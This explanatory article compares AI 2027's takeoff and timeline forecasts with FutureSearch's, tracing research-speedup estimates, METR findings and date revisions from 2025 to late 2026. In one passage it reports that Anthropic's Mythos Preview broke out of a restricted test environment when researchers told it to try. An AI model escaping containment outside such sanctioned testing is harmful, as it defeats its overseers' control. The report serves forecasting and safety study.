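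Schwarz wrote in 2025 that FutureSearch might publish another piece about takeoff, but it does not seem to have done so. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) has no takeoff numbers, though in it Schwarz wonders whether research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government will slow development that much.

### The case for a fast takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a feedback loop in which AIs that do research improve their own software and so become better researchers, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. They express the balance between these effects as *r*, the number of times the value of AI research labor doubles when the total research done doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, even with no new chips, while below 1 progress slows.

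Their value for *r* is about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of takeoff, used 2 in 2022 and has since lowered it to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think it is probably near or below 1 once you account for the need for data and experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that such estimates mostly measure how much less computing power it takes to match an old result, which leaves out abilities the old methods could never have reached. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs.

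This point is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that *r* is 4. They derived that number from their guess that humans would need five years to get from the median researcher to the best. If humans needed ten years, *r* would be about 2.3.

The most common objection is that experiments take time and computing power, however clever the researchers are. According to Amdahl's law, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of the time, the whole project can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. An AI that chose experiments twice as valuable would double the pace of progress without running them any faster. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also argues that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently, and notes that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better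 algorithms.

The survey of AI company staff gives this reply some support. Respondents thought a company staffed with its best researchers would make progress about six times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers, given the same computers. But this estimate compares humans with each other, and the multiplier of 250 requires the gains to continue well beyond the best human researchers.

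The record since 2020 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because computing power was growing quickly the whole time. According to a counterargument in a LessWrong discussion, *Full automation of AI R and D probably yields a large speed*, larger experiments make new discoveries easy to find. Once computing power stops growing quickly, researchers use up the easy discoveries and progress slows again. The argument depends on the assumption that AI would still be slower than humans at learning new ideas. If that assumption is right, the argument applies directly to a forecast that holds training compute fixed.

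### Later evidence on the speedup

The AI Futures Project's own view of takeoff has become less aggressive. In the AXRP interview, Lifland called the human-only times the biggest weakness of the old method, because it is hard to know how to even ask someone for such a number. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 does not use them. It includes growth in computing power and treats coding separately from research taste. Lifland recalled that in the new model, even unlimited coding labor would speed up software progress only about 15-fold, because the company could still run only a limited number of experiments. Further speedup would have to come mainly from better research taste.

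In the 2025 supplement, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median settings and counting only improvements in taste, each takes about 1.2 times as long. The doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. In the interview, Lifland's median was two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, with about a 20% chance of more than ten years. An automated coder can replace the company's human coders but lacks the superhuman coder's huge advantage in speed and numbers. Part of the increase from one year to two therefore comes from measuring from an earlier milestone.

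In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also began to simulate the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI, which made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower again. If FutureSearch's forecasters had this kind of delay in mind, they were right to include it.

The same update collects estimates of how much AI already speeds up coding. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of 4 times on average. Kokotajlo estimated 2 times. The host of AXRP noted that METR now struggles to measure the speedup because hardly anyone is willing to work without AI for comparison.

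Research may speed up less than coding does. Mowshowitz says METR found that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is the closest thing to a measurement of the progress multiplier. If AI's help with research explains the whole increase, half of progress used to come from computing power, and that half has not sped up, then software progress must be about three times as fast as before. This rough calculation puts the multiplier near 3 before superhuman coders exist, which would make Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 5 look reasonable, or even low. FutureSearch's numbers imply a multiplier of only about 4.5 for an AI that does the whole job of the best researcher, which would then be hard to defend.

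There is less evidence about research taste, which matters most for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. If these results carry over to real research, the step could be very short. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless are a reason to doubt that they do.

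## How the disagreement was discussed and how the dates moved

### The argument over the title

When AI 2027 came out, readers noticed that its forecasters expected superhuman coders later than its title suggested. A critic on the forum LessWrong cited their medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 and complained that, by those estimates, the warning would lose credibility just before people needed it.

Lifland replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for everyone who contributed to the timelines supplement, and added that the people with the 2033 median had not written the scenario. Everyone who did write it gave at least about a 20% chance of superhuman coders by 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. But Lifland accepted that the project could lose credibility if superhuman coders hadn't arrived by then, and that a longer story might have been better.

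Another reader later questioned what the authors meant by the most likely outcome. If they wrote the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, it would tend to end too early. Suppose each of two steps has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. Picking the most likely length for each step gives a total of two years, which has only a 16% chance. The most likely total is four years, at 33%. This problem affects the scenario's plot more than the timelines model, which simulates whole paths, so the most likely year can be found from its results.

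The title *AI 2027* was still causing confusion in January 2026, when newspapers reported that the project had pushed back its dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that The Guardian, The Independent and others exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Several also mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view.

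### FutureSearch's public reply

Schwarz explained FutureSearch's later dates in a LessWrong post, partly for people who hadn't read the 24-page supplement. The disagreement was friendly, and Schwarz called the other forecasts "excellently done". Schwarz also pointed out that the supplement's headline chart shows within-model forecasts, which put much more probability on 2027 than the forecasters' final views did.

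Max Harms, another LessWrong writer, had suggested treating FutureSearch's dates as roughly those of the prediction markets, with Lifland somewhat faster. Schwarz broadly agreed but noted that the market forecasts were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder should come first, so a forecaster who gives it the same date as the markets give AGI is predicting slower progress than the markets imply. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold that gave even odds of AGI by 2030, three years before FutureSearch's final date for a superhuman coder.

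### Events that the model leaves out

Schwarz gives three reasons why the group's final median was later than its model date. First, governments might intervene more, or a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might disrupt the industry. Second, a leading company might stumble, for example if OpenAI lost the lawsuit over its for-profit arm. Third, the companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

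Lifland's final date was also later than the model's, but mainly because he thought the model itself might be wrong. So far that has been the better reason, since the project's own corrections moved its dates by years, while it is hard to find an outside event that has delayed AI research by even a few months.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its AI. FutureSearch saw this as the kind of government friction it had predicted. But the dispute was over contracts and terms of use, and it doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's research. A deliberate slowdown is still possible, and would delay superhuman coders for one of the reasons FutureSearch gave.

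The critic who objected to the title on LessWrong expected AI companies to have trouble raising money, and argued that if superhuman coders were still a year away in 2027, investors might stop paying and AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later. OpenAI's planned research budget for 2028 was $183 billion, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. Lifland doubted that funding would drop so sharply, because AI that close to superhuman coding would bring in revenue and attract investment. The evidence so far favors Lifland. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and the company's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.

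In October 2025, FutureSearch reviewed the priorities of five companies. It thought OpenAI had shifted strongly toward consumer products, such as the video app Sora and shopping features, and had apparently built its coding agent, Codex, to compete with Claude Code. Google DeepMind had not changed course, and FutureSearch considered Google too large, slow and regulated to bring about anything like AI 2027. Meta and xAI were busy with social media and chatbot companions.

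FutureSearch's judgment about OpenAI has held up worst. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing how its agents maintained its research infrastructure and how its researchers ran several agents at once. FutureSearch had also expected Anthropic, the one company it thought was focused on speeding up research, to hold back for safety. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to roughly 40 organizations in April 2026, but limiting a release doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own research, which is what matters in AI 2027.

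### Later dates in 2025

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | early 2028 | 2030 | November 2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | no new forecast |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | 2031 (Schwarz only, for superhuman coder) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | no new forecast |
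| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | no new forecast |

*Median dates. In the last two rows, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.*

In February 2025, before the scenario came out, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast from 2027 to 2028, citing the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason. In May, Lifland revised the model, moving its median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030.

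AI Futures Project lists the later changes in AGI dates. These are easier to follow than the coding dates because the milestone stayed the same. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, and to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, and to 2035 in November. Lifland attributes the July change to corrections to the model and to "downlift" (evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down). The November change came from early results of the project's next model.

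In its October review, FutureSearch called this drift "(light) evidence" that it had been right to expect later dates. It also described its original forecast as "about 3x longer" than the others, which is true only in comparison with Jurkovic's. Counting from April 2025, FutureSearch's model date of January 2032 was 6.75 years away. Jurkovic's was in 2027, or about 2.25 years away if we take the middle of the year, so FutureSearch's was three times as far off. Lifland's December 2028 was almost 3.7 years away, so FutureSearch's was only 1.8 times as far off. The ratios are smaller for the final forecasts, at about 2.6 for Jurkovic and 1.6 for Lifland.

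The new model of December 2025 seemed to strengthen FutureSearch's case. AI Futures Project reported that it gave 2032 for the superhuman coder, the same year as FutureSearch's model date. The model's main coding milestone was the automated coder, which is easier to reach, so dates for that milestone are not quite comparable with dates for the superhuman coder.

The two forecasts reached similar dates for different reasons. FutureSearch expected AI to take longer to close the gaps between RE-Bench and real work, while the new model projected a smaller speedup from AI's help with research. The project said that its modeling changes had moved its dates more than new evidence about AI had. The match therefore gives some support to FutureSearch's date, but very little to its reasons. Kokotajlo also reported an intuition that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly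 deferred to the model, and agreement between forecasters who defer to the same model is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Earlier dates in 2026

The trend reversed within months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable quantities, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The scenario has superhuman coders arriving 23 months after its publication, while FutureSearch's model date was 81 months after, which would be about 28% of the scenario's pace. That is far below 75%, though the comparison is generous to the scenario because its authors graded it themselves and the measurable quantities reveal less about the hardest gaps. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

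In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their automated-coder medians about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project explains that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo now used a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At 4 months per doubling, that change makes his forecast about six months earlier. It rests on his impression of one model, which is weaker evidence than the faster trend.

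FutureSearch published its one-year review the same month. The review has no byline, but its author names the other four people from FutureSearch who studied the AI 2027 models, which leaves Schwarz. Schwarz moved from 2032 to 2031 and still thought superhuman coders were unlikely to arrive by March 2027. This was one person's revision rather than a new group forecast. It is unclear whether 2031 allows for outside events, since 2032 was the group's model date and 2033 was its final median. Schwarz wrote in October of having shorter timelines than the FutureSearch median, and so may never have fully agreed with either number.

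Schwarz's reasons had more to do with the scenario's realism than with the seven gaps. The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon resembled parts of the story, and so did Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws and broken out of a restricted test environment when researchers told it to try. The political parallels are almost no evidence of when AI will be able to replace programmers. Mythos is better evidence, because finding flaws in an operating system requires understanding a large codebase well. But it is easy to check whether a break-in works, so Mythos's success doesn't resolve FutureSearch's biggest doubt, which is about work without clear feedback.

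Schwarz also cited the faster growth in time horizons but did not publish a new run of the model. If the change from 5.5 months per doubling to 4 affected only FutureSearch's time-horizon gap, it would shorten the forecast by about three and a half months. If AI were closing every gap that much faster, the forecast would shorten by about 20 months. One year is between the two, which seems reasonable for a forecaster who was unsure how far the improvement would carry over to real work.

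By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had added two methods to the project's time-horizon forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version of the second method, Kokotajlo assumed a current speedup of 2, a speedup of 20 for an automated coder, and that the speedup minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in May 2028.

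All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the team admitted that it might have been unconsciously biased toward its existing views. Lifland again moved the model's forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than in 2025. AI Futures Project also decided that its dates would from then on assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. FutureSearch's final median of 2033 allows for government action, so its model date of January 2032 is now the fairer comparison.

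Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were more than two years apart in August, not much less than the three-year gap between Lifland's and FutureSearch's model dates in 2025. When a reader pointed out that the two colleagues' forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

### The November 2026 update

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, after an 11-week investigation. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the main figures. Since October 2025, an index combining many test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself caused about 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

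If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had expected one sooner than the others did, and he had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

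They used several methods, and most gave dates in 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September, even without further acceleration. The main model gave February when they kept only the simulated paths that matched METR's estimate. Extrapolating Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors.

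A superhuman AI researcher does the coding as well as the rest of the job, so a 2027 date for one is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's 2032 date for a superhuman coder. But the November update defines the researcher milestone less strictly, roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers over the best human team working without AI. The 2025 definition required 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies. A company could therefore reach the new milestone somewhat before it had a superhuman coder in the original sense. METR's index also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, which FutureSearch had always expected AI to master first.

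Some readers thought the project had overreacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. Mowshowitz also thought that forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress.

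Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli thinks Anthropic may have had more computing power for experiments. If so, AI contributed less, and the feedback loop is weaker than the November forecasts assume. METR's evidence about training compute is also redacted from the public report, so outsiders can't check it. Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research may not lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI may lack the data it needs in other fields. That would delay the later milestones but not the superhuman coder.

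Neither of these objections is a reason to wait until the 2030s. Forecasters with backgrounds like those at FutureSearch have also predicted AI progress badly in recent years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move FutureSearch's dates earlier, though Todd's findings are about superforecasters in general and events nearer than those FutureSearch forecast.

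FutureSearch does not seem to have published a new date since April 2026, so its latest public estimate is still Schwarz's 2031, made seven months before METR's report. Neither FutureSearch nor the AI Futures Project seems to have said that any company already has a superhuman coder.
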